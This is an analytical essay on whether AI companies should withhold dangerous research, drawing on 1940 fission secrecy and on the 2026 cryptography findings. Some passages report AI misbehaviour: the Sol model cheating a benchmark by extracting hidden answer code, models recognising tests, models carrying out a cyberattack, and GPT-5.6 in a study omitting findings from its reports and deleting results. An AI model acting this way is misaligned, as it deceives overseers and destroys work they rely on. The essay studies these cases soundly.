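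Sharing a withheld result privately with rivals may be the best evidence of a safety motive, because a company that wants to stay ahead has good reason not to share it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the companies that withhold a result for safety tell their rivals, and only one in twenty of those with commercial motives does. Assuming the two motives are equally likely at the start, the chance of a safety motive is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent, if the company told its rivals, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent, if it did not.

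So telling rivals about a withheld result is strong evidence of a safety motive. Silence is much weaker evidence of a commercial one, because a company that is sincerely worried may decide that a result is too dangerous to share with anybody, or may not know how to share it. OpenAI, describing its talks with the groups that had replicated GPT-2, said such conversations were difficult because they meant speaking candidly about proprietary systems and because it was unclear whom to contact in other organisations.

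The calculation treats safety and profit as alternatives, but OpenAI cited both for GPT-4. The physicists' motives were mixed too. Szilard withheld his reactor paper because he feared a German bomb, and he also used it to get money for experiments. In such cases, it matters whether the company would still have withheld the result if it had expected to lose money by doing so. We cannot tell with GPT-4, because keeping its methods secret served both purposes.

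## A current case: the cryptography results withheld in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they were withholding research on weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. A commercial motive for withholding is harder to see here than it was with GPT-4, because neither company had an obvious way to sell the research.

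Both companies had promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They were also adding safeguards so that their models, including the ones they sell, would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not name the affected algorithms.

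### What a weakness in cryptography is

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over the open internet, and lets a computer prove its identity with a digital signature. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker has to recover them from the product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker who sees the result has to work out the number.

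Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers assume that both are because many people have looked for a quick solution and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) called such assumptions shaky in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* and warned that AI-powered mathematics might break the encryption that depends on them.

A weakness is a way to solve the problem faster than any previously known method, and its seriousness depends on how much faster it is. The best published attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. If someone found a method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a cryptographer would call the curve broken, but an attack at that speed would still take 40,000 years. With a method that took 2⁸⁰ steps, it would take two weeks.

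Post-quantum standards are the planned replacement for both RSA and elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both quickly, though nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that Lyman Briggs ran in 1940, therefore issued new standards that work on ordinary computers. The main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new standards do not share the weaknesses they found.

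So a replacement already existed, though it was designed for a different threat. But it can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for eavesdropping and code-breaking, says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later.

### What officials said

On 2 December, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and called this a "significant threat". Rumours had already been spreading for days that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with implications for encryption, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption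 Threat* quotes a cryptographer who was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA, and reports that eight companies backed the switch the same day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

That same Wednesday, the NSA signed a much calmer notice with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office. The three agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

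The notices can both be right. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would not threaten bank accounts this year, but an agency whose messages have to stay secret for decades should worry that someone will improve the method. The agencies gave no details, so readers could not tell whether this was the explanation.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to adopt them faster. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) points out that this statement seems to refer to lattice research Anthropic had published three days earlier, not to the withheld findings.

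Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more that day. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in current use, and was unrelated to Anthropic's published work. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not say which algorithms were affected or whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but he said that anyone who had treated the timetable as optional was mistaken.

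Investors had to guess which systems were at risk. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner authorised a payment. Its price fell from about $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December to around $43,300 by Saturday, when the companies published their statement. The Rupture Brief reports that the price then rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply during the week. That Saturday, a US official told Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food".

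### Why Anthropic published other attacks

Anthropic had published an attack on another system in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, attacked HAWK, a candidate US standard for post-quantum signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 in usage fees, and effectively halved the key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in powers of two, so halving it makes an attack far more than twice as fast. In the earlier example, going from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴ would cut the attack from 11 trillion years to 18 seconds. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the paper was published, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

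On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Before publishing, Anthropic shared the results with the US government and with the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Anthropic said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but that they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

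Whether anyone uses the affected system explains part of the difference. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could withdraw it. But lattice cryptography is in wide use. Whitehouse told Martin that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The lattice papers were safer to publish because nobody can run the attack without a large quantum computer, and even then it would not break the standards. A better explanation is therefore how soon an attacker could use the result against a system that people depend on. We can't check this for the withheld findings because the companies are keeping that secret too.

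Users of the affected systems have a replacement, so the government could tell them what to do. This helps to explain why it announced anything at all, but not why it kept the results secret.

Government advice may also have influenced these decisions. Anthropic told the government about the lattice papers and still published them, so telling the government did not always lead to secrecy. But a usable weakness in current systems is also what the NSA would ask a company to withhold, so these cases can't show whether the companies would have made the same decision without the agency's advice.

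The NSA also has its own interest in secrecy, because it can read more foreign messages if nobody else knows about a weakness. But if that were its only concern, it would have been odd for the agency to urge everyone to replace the vulnerable systems.

### How the case compares with 1940

| | American fission papers, 1940 | Cryptography findings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the result | University physicists, mostly at Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, with unreleased models |
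| Who heard first | Colleagues such as Szilard and Pegram, or a journal editor | The US government |
| Who reviewed it | Breit's subcommittee of six | US officials; the companies named no outside panel |
| What they announced | Nothing | That some cryptography in current use has weaknesses |
| What defence existed | None against a bomb | Post-quantum standards |
| What ends the withholding | The end of the danger, which in practice meant the end of the war | No stated condition |

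Withholding serves a different purpose when a defence exists. Fermi and Pegram needed only to keep the carbon result from German physicists, and nobody outside the small group working on reactors had to act on it. In 2026 the people who run websites, banks and software all have to replace their cryptography, and they won't do it unless somebody gives them a reason.

The secrecy could end naturally once vulnerable systems are no longer in use. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. But a US executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Even in 2035, publishing the method could expose messages that someone recorded in 2026, so the companies might have reason to withhold it for much longer than the physicists did.

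Outside review is weaker than it was in 1940. Whitehouse's confirmation is useful evidence that the discovery is real, but his agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Anthropic had let a panel examine the lattice results before publishing them, so a confidential review by named outsiders was at least possible.

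### The pause in research

In 1940 American physicists went from voluntary review to government contracts over several months, and two years later the Army took over. The AI companies went to the government first and soon paused research as well as publication. Citing two unnamed sources, a Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had stopped in November.

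The NSA is also considering rules for any work that continues. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research. The agency would see significant code-breaking results first and would limit what paying customers can do with AI in this area. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

If the NSA saw the result first, the process would resemble the National Defense Research Committee's rules more than Breit's review, because officials rather than other scientists would judge the result. Security clearances could also cause the same trouble over citizenship that Fermi and Szilard had on Briggs's subcommittee. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work once the government classified it.

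OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" claimed the right to decide who sees such work and when. According to Reuters' sources, AI researchers and cryptographers have privately complained about the pause. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that American consumers, businesses and the government could be more exposed if researchers can't look for vulnerabilities.

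### Whether slowing research stops adversaries

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, makes the best-known case against slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defends stress-testing cryptography as a way to strengthen it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her as saying that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

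Her argument is about doing research, whereas the companies are withholding results. They can consistently accept her argument and still publish nothing about their methods, as long as they keep looking for weaknesses and report them to the people who can fix them. A pause in research, however, leaves defenders knowing less about which systems are weak while foreign laboratories continue.

Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which supports her. They have not said whether they found the same weakness, but either way, models at more than one company can now do this kind of work. Under the lead-time model, a secret should not last long when several capable rivals are looking for it. According to Reuters' sources, the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind American AI. If both figures applied to code-breaking,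 the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. They probably don't apply exactly, because Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

The history of fission is less favourable to her argument, because it shows that adversaries make some discoveries quickly and miss others for years. German physicists had the plutonium idea within about two months of Turner, but Soviet physicists did not think of a lattice of uranium lumps until 1943, more than three years after the Americans, and then only with a hint from spies. A delay can also be useful even if it doesn't prevent the discovery, because every month gives more organisations time to switch.

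The research could also help an adversary who stole it. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to crack encryption. This fear is reasonable, since Soviet physicists got the plutonium idea from spies nearly three years after Turner had it. Pausing the research reduces the risk because spies cannot steal a weakness that a company has not found.

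Whether a pause makes sense then depends on which would happen sooner, a theft or an independent discovery. If foreign laboratories are about three months behind, they may not need to steal much. If they are a year or more behind in code-breaking, poor security at an American company could be the greater danger, but improving that security would be less disruptive than stopping the research. I think this favours Goldwasser on the pause, though the companies still have a good case for withholding their methods. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". That is probably true in the long run, but defenders need the monopoly only until they have replaced the old systems.

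### Whether the warning told rivals where to look

A public warning can shorten a rival's search. Before December, a foreign laboratory might have spent months attacking elliptic curves without knowing whether there was anything to find. It now knows that some widely used system has a weakness that current AI models can find. The NSA announced that the discovery existed, so rivals did not have to infer it from missing papers, as Soviet physicists had to do with the American bomb project.

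Outsiders soon began to narrow down which algorithms the discovery affected. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that any of them was broken. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the flagged methods that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer.

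The security writer Bruce Schneier then said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of those curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces posts in which he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The Financial Times, however, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048. None of this confirms Valsorda's guess, but a rival with a capable model could test it with little effort.

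A hypothetical example shows how much time a clue could save. Suppose a laboratory could attack five kinds of system, only one has a weakness, and each takes four months to examine. A laboratory that knows only that a weakness exists will on average find it in the third system, after 12 months. If a warning points to one system, the search takes four months. If it points to two, the average is six. Officials can therefore protect some of the lead by listing sound systems alongside the weak one, but the operators of the sound systems then have to replace them too.

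General advice to adopt post-quantum standards reveals less than a list of methods to remove, because it applies to both RSA and elliptic curves. But officials had been giving that advice for years, and Whitehouse's remarks suggest that many organisations had not treated it as urgent. The NSA needed a new reason to persuade them, and the strongest it could give was that someone had found a real weakness.

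Disclosing so little also did harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail led people to speculate that RSA or elliptic curves were completely broken, and that banks might be vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their cryptography and take important systems down. Naming the affected algorithm would help them decide what to replace first, but every rival would also learn which one to attack.

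This makes the companies' refusal to give exact discovery timelines easier to understand. A rival that learned a model had found the weakness in a weekend would know that the search took little effort and was worth starting. The same timelines would help an outsider judge how long the secret is likely to last.

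## Setting triggers for withholding AI research

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to withhold after they had the results, as the physicists had done in 1940. A laboratory that wants to decide in advance has to choose an event that will trigger withholding and someone to act when it happens. The physicists never wrote such a rule, but the events that pushed them towards secrecy are a reasonable place to start.

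| What moved the physicists | Nearest equivalent in AI | Who could observe it | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neutron count | A test that shows a model has crossed a danger threshold | The developer and any evaluators it lets in | Sometimes, if the test is reliable |
| Fear of a German bomb | Fear of China, of criminals or of the models themselves | Everyone | Yes, but it doesn't single out any result |
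| War | A war, or a disaster caused by AI | Everyone | Probably not |
| An alarming paper | A break-in by AI agents, or a published method of misuse | Everyone, once it is public | Only for the results that come after it |
| Government money | Government control over sales | The company and officials | Only after a model exists |

### Looking for a decisive measurement

In 1939 physicists had a clear dividing line at one neutron per fission. AI companies have tried to draw similar lines with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that they define before they test a model. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and found that none reached the "High" threshold in AI self-improvement.

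This is the kind of conditional plan that Szilard and his critics could have made in 1935. But OpenAI released all three models with extra safeguards, so crossing a threshold didn't mean withholding anything. The thresholds also apply to finished models. Researchers know how to build a model months before their company tests it, so a trigger for withholding papers would have to measure the research itself.

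AI tests are also less reliable than neutron counts. Counting neutrons doesn't change how many uranium releases, but an AI model can cheat on a test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Szilard and Fermi, by contrast, worked in the same building and checked each other's neutron counts by different methods without needing anyone's approval.

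An OpenAI researcher goes further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers can no longer learn how they would behave unwatched. The researcher expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new. That seems too strong, since METR did catch Sol cheating. But a threshold is a poor trigger for withholding research if a model can recognise the test and stay below it.

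Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research might make a better trigger, because it concerns research directly. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes two such claims. Anthropic said Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its production systems. Weco, another AI company, said its agent had rebuilt its own research software in eight days, unattended, and called this the first experimental evidence of consistent self-improvement.

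The 80 per cent figure is a weaker measure of speed than it seems. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a researcher's time and Claude does four-fifths of it instantly, the researcher saves 32 per cent of the time and works about one and a half times as fast. If coding takes up 10 per cent of the time, the researcher works less than 10 per cent faster.

A closer equivalent of *k* would be the size of each round of AI-made improvements compared with the round before. If the first round speeds up research by 10 per cent, the next by 5 and the next by 2.5, the total gain levels off at around 20 per cent. If each round is larger than the last, the gains keep growing. A company would have to observe several rounds to know which was happening, so the process would already have started by then. Nobody outside could repeat the measurement without the company's models.

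### Enemies, alarms and money

Most of the physicists Szilard approached feared the German government, and keeping a paper from everyone was a workable way to keep it from Germany. People who worry about AI have several adversaries in mind. The Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Someone worried about DeepSeek would withhold methods, while someone worried about criminals would restrict access to models, but neither step helps much if the danger is a model running on its developer's own computers. The Chinese site Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) summarises interviews with more than 20 people inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that several considered internal use as dangerous as public release.

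The events of 1940 suggest that waiting for a war before withholding AI research would be a mistake. The fall of France made Breit's review much easier to set up, but by then the French neutron count had been in print for fourteen months.

Alarming events have already changed what AI companies do. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its systems on 16 July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. It also mentions that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus.

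In 1940 the neptunium letter helped Breit persuade physicists to withhold papers. The alarms of 2026 mostly led people to restrict models instead. That is understandable, because a model caused the break-in, but it doesn't settle what a company should do with a paper that would help others build a similar model.

Government money has the weakest equivalent in AI. Physicists accepted secrecy along with the government's money, but AI companies pay for their own research. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" and that a congressional commission recommended a programme on that model. But the government's practical hold over the companies in 2026 has been its power to stop them selling a model.

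### Who would act

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes Fermi's later remark that secrecy "was not started by generals". He gave most of the credit to Szilard, an outsider who kept raising the subject. Many people now warn of danger from AI, including some who run AI companies. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry had not solved its safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

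These warnings are much more general than Szilard's, who went to Fermi's office to talk about one number. An outsider can't make such a specific appeal about a company's unpublished result, because he doesn't know it exists. The nearest equivalent to Szilard would be an employee, who could raise the matter with a manager but might break a contract by telling a rival.

Pegram was a trusted senior figure who could also decide whether Columbia published. In AI, the most trusted people tend not to have that authority. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic on the possibility of an intelligence explosion (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Its lead co-author, Alan Chan, warned that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Hinton is prominent enough to be heard anywhere, but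 he has no authority to stop a company from publishing a paper.

Gibbons compares the power of AI company heads to release a model with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and points out that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A company could likewise require a second signature on risky papers from someone who doesn't report to the chief executive.

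No editor in AI can do what John Tate did, even for the most prominent results. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem, and announced it in a tweet during the World Cup final, before any editor had seen it. The tweet had over 39 million views by 27 July. A preprint server, which posts papers before peer review, could refuse a dangerous paper, but the author could post it on a company blog within minutes.

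The number of papers is a problem too. On 6 October OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub at once, according to Huxiu. Each of Breit's six reviewers would have needed 18 working weeks to spend an hour on every one. Any committee for AI research would need software to sort the papers first, and the software's mistakes would affect the committee's decisions.

The US government has become involved earlier with AI than it did with fission, when Admiral Bowen told physicists to censor themselves. On 12 June 2026 it used an export-control directive to pull Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied, according to The Next Web, that the vulnerabilities were minor and publicly known, and that GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

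According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, officials also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns. On 26 June the company gave a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It released the models publicly on 9 July. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model to clear such a process.

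Nobody outside the government can tell what would make it step in again. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House has a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has ruled out a central approval agency under President Trump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *AI #176 Part 2*, objects that companies face an "opaque, arbitrary ad hoc process" instead. The dispute over Fable 5 supports Mowshowitz's objection, because outsiders couldn't judge without a published threshold whether Anthropic or the government was right about how serious the flaw was.

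### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz collects the usual objections from the 43 works she reviewed and from their critics. AI has uses across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one. Software is hard to detect and easy to copy. Private companies lead the research, and experts disagree about the risks in a way that governments did not after Hiroshima.

The last two objections apply less to a comparison with the events of 1939 and 1940 than to one with later nuclear history. Universities led fission research then, officials showed little interest, and physicists disagreed about whether a bomb was possible. In these respects, Breit's committee is a closer precedent for AI than the Manhattan Project or nuclear inspections are.

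The breadth of AI's uses is a better objection, because it increases the harm done by withholding. In the earlier worked example, a six-month delay did 1 unit of harm, and withholding was worthwhile when the chance of danger was above 2.5 per cent. If a training method would also speed up medical research, and delaying it does 10 units of harm, the chance of danger has to be above 25 per cent. This is a reason to withhold only a few, specific results, such as an attack on a particular system.

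Software is easy to copy, and a rival who learns an AI method may already have the chips to use it. Germany, by contrast, could have read Fermi's carbon paper and still lacked clean graphite. Withholding an AI method therefore hinders rivals more while the secret holds, but the secret is harder to keep because employees change jobs.

Some critics object to secrecy itself. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz summarises, argue that it can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and undermine the trust needed for cooperation. The Manhattan Project's long neglect of thermal diffusion supports the point about deliberation. On trust, Hatz cites Boudreaux's account of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese researchers could easily see American secrecy about AI in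 the same way.

Openness can also help defenders. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this argument in a 2020 paper on the offence-defence balance of scientific knowledge. They argued that whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders depends on how likely attackers were to get the knowledge anyway, how well they could use it, and whether defenders can find a fix and spread it. Disclosure works well for many software flaws because developers can send users a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming the same for AI, since many of its misuses exploit weaknesses in people or institutions that a patch can't fix.

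Their test leads to different decisions for different results. If Anthropic was right that the Fable 5 vulnerabilities were already public, withholding details of them protected no one. Screening companies could repair the DNA software that Microsoft's researchers had fooled, so publishing after a delay made sense. No similar repair exists for a better general training method, and publishing it would help both careful and careless developers.

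Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, show which policies failed, or make ambitious proposals seem less strange. That is fair, but a failed policy is a warning only to people whose situation shares the conditions that caused the failure. She also reports Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that the nuclear case is a sample of one.

### How current proposals define restricted research

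*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would go much further than withholding papers. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, and research that would make the treaty harder to enforce. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from making the discoveries, whereas Szilard wanted trusted physicists to continue their work in private.

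The main proposed limit is on the computing power used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted.

Research erodes those limits by reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model as capable as one that exceeds the upper limit today could then fall below the lower limit, where nobody would be checking. A single discovery can speed up the decline. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that yearly rate.

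The restrictions would end when the danger did, as Breit's were supposed to, but the drafters suggest what that might mean: years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They expect this could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

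Joliot doubted in 1939 that everyone would keep the pact, and Szilard had no way to reassure him. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check whether researchers comply, including interviews, search warrants, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. It separates banned research from "controlled" research, which could go ahead under monitoring. Researchers doing controlled work would register their plans in advance and submit their results for review before publication.

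Registering plans could help with papers like McMillan and Abelson's, because the two physicists saw no danger to ask about. A reviewer who read a plan to bombard uranium with neutrons would at least have known what they were looking for. But to see the danger, he would also have had to think of plutonium, and Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Scher also leaves open what the agreement should ban, so his reviewers would still lack the principle that Turner asked Szilard for in 1940.

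Detection would be difficult too. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in total, outside monitored buildings. Much of the early work on a new method could therefore legally happen without monitoring. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting tests of whether an idea still works at full scale, because these usually need far more chips.

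Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If the rate of discovery is proportional to effort, the average wait for a discovery would become 10 to 100 times longer. But AI systems may soon do most of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

### Limits on the power to classify research

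An American law that classified private AI research would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the law as a classic prior restraint, which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

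A working attack on cryptography in current use might pass that test. A more efficient way to train models probably would not, because several other things would have to happen before the paper led to a disaster. The law is therefore least likely to support secrecy for general methods, which are the main target of the draft treaty's restrictions.

Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as the best precedent, but they also describe a less favourable case. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and export rules required him to get a government licence before sharing it. A federal district court agreed with him that the rule restrained his speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the legal status of software remains unsettled.

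They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. If so, the government can restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper, though Congress would have to pass a new law to set up an approval system. A company can still withhold its own work voluntarily or at an official's request.

### AI agents that withhold findings

The physicists never had to consider that their instruments might hide a result. In November 2026, Kezin, hronir and Chua tested whether AI agents would hide one, in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*. They told four models, GPT-5.6, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, that they were autonomous research agents who had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. Each agent had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. The prompt mentioned that such reports often leaked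 to the military.

The researchers used eight main findings each from mathematics, biology and physics. Five of the eight had both beneficial and harmful uses. Each prompt also included two or three additional findings from the same field. None of the prompts described anything as dangerous. For example, one stated only that the agent had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, so the agent had to recognise for itself that this would break much of today's encryption.

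GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the episodes it also deleted the result. In one, it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof and reported only the ordinary findings. The other three models rarely deleted anything, and always reported the deletions they made.

The prompts made secrecy unusually attractive. If no human can find a result in a lifetime, the agent has little reason to worry that others will find it independently, which was Snow's main argument against restraint. The agents also had no trusted colleague to consult. In a real laboratory they might behave differently or suspect a test, so the rates don't measure how often GPT-5.6 would hide a finding in ordinary use.

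The difference between the models matters more than the exact rates. When Turner worried about his plutonium idea, he asked Szilard whether to withhold it, and the *Physical Review* kept the paper. GPT-5.6 often made the decision alone and left nothing for anyone to review. A laboratory that uses agents for research should require them to send any worrying result to a named person through a private channel, and should keep copies the agents can't delete. Otherwise its review committee may never learn about the result.

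### A written rule applied to an invented result

Suppose that a researcher at a large AI company finds a training method that seems to reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the usual computing power. The company has already adopted this rule:

| Part of the rule | What the company has agreed |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any unpublished method that cuts the computing needed more than threefold, counting its combined effect with other unpublished methods |
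| Reviewer | A panel of six, four of them from outside the company; two objections are enough to withhold |
| Recipients | Named evaluators and safety researchers, including some at rival companies |
| Expected lead time | An estimate that the panel writes down, with its reasons |
| End date | Six months after registration, or earlier if the panel's purpose is met or someone else publishes the method |

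The trigger for withholding is a gain equal to about one year of ordinary progress. Because the trigger is a number, the author doesn't have to recognise the danger. Counting methods together prevents a company from staying below the trigger by splitting a fourfold gain into two twofold ones.

The researcher registers the paper on 1 March by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash reveals nothing about the method, but she can use it later to prove that she had the paper on that date. It serves the same purpose as Tate's date of receipt but doesn't require an editor.

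The company spends March repeating the experiment on more chips. If the saving fell below threefold, she could publish on 1 April, but suppose it shrinks only to fivefold. The panel meets, and two members object to publication, explaining that officials who use computing limits need time to lower them. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 2 × 10²³ FLOP to stop the same model.

If one in five methods that reach the panel passes the larger test, four in five authors wait one month and the fifth waits up to six. The average delay is then at most two months, which is modest given that the process catches the methods that matter.

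The panel then estimates its lead. It thinks three rivals might find the method, each taking 18 months on average, and it treats the risk of a leak as a fourth rival with the same average. The earlier lead-time formula implies that the secret should last 18/4, or 4.5 months, with about a one in three chance of lasting the five months until 1 September. The officials should therefore plan to change their limits by early summer.

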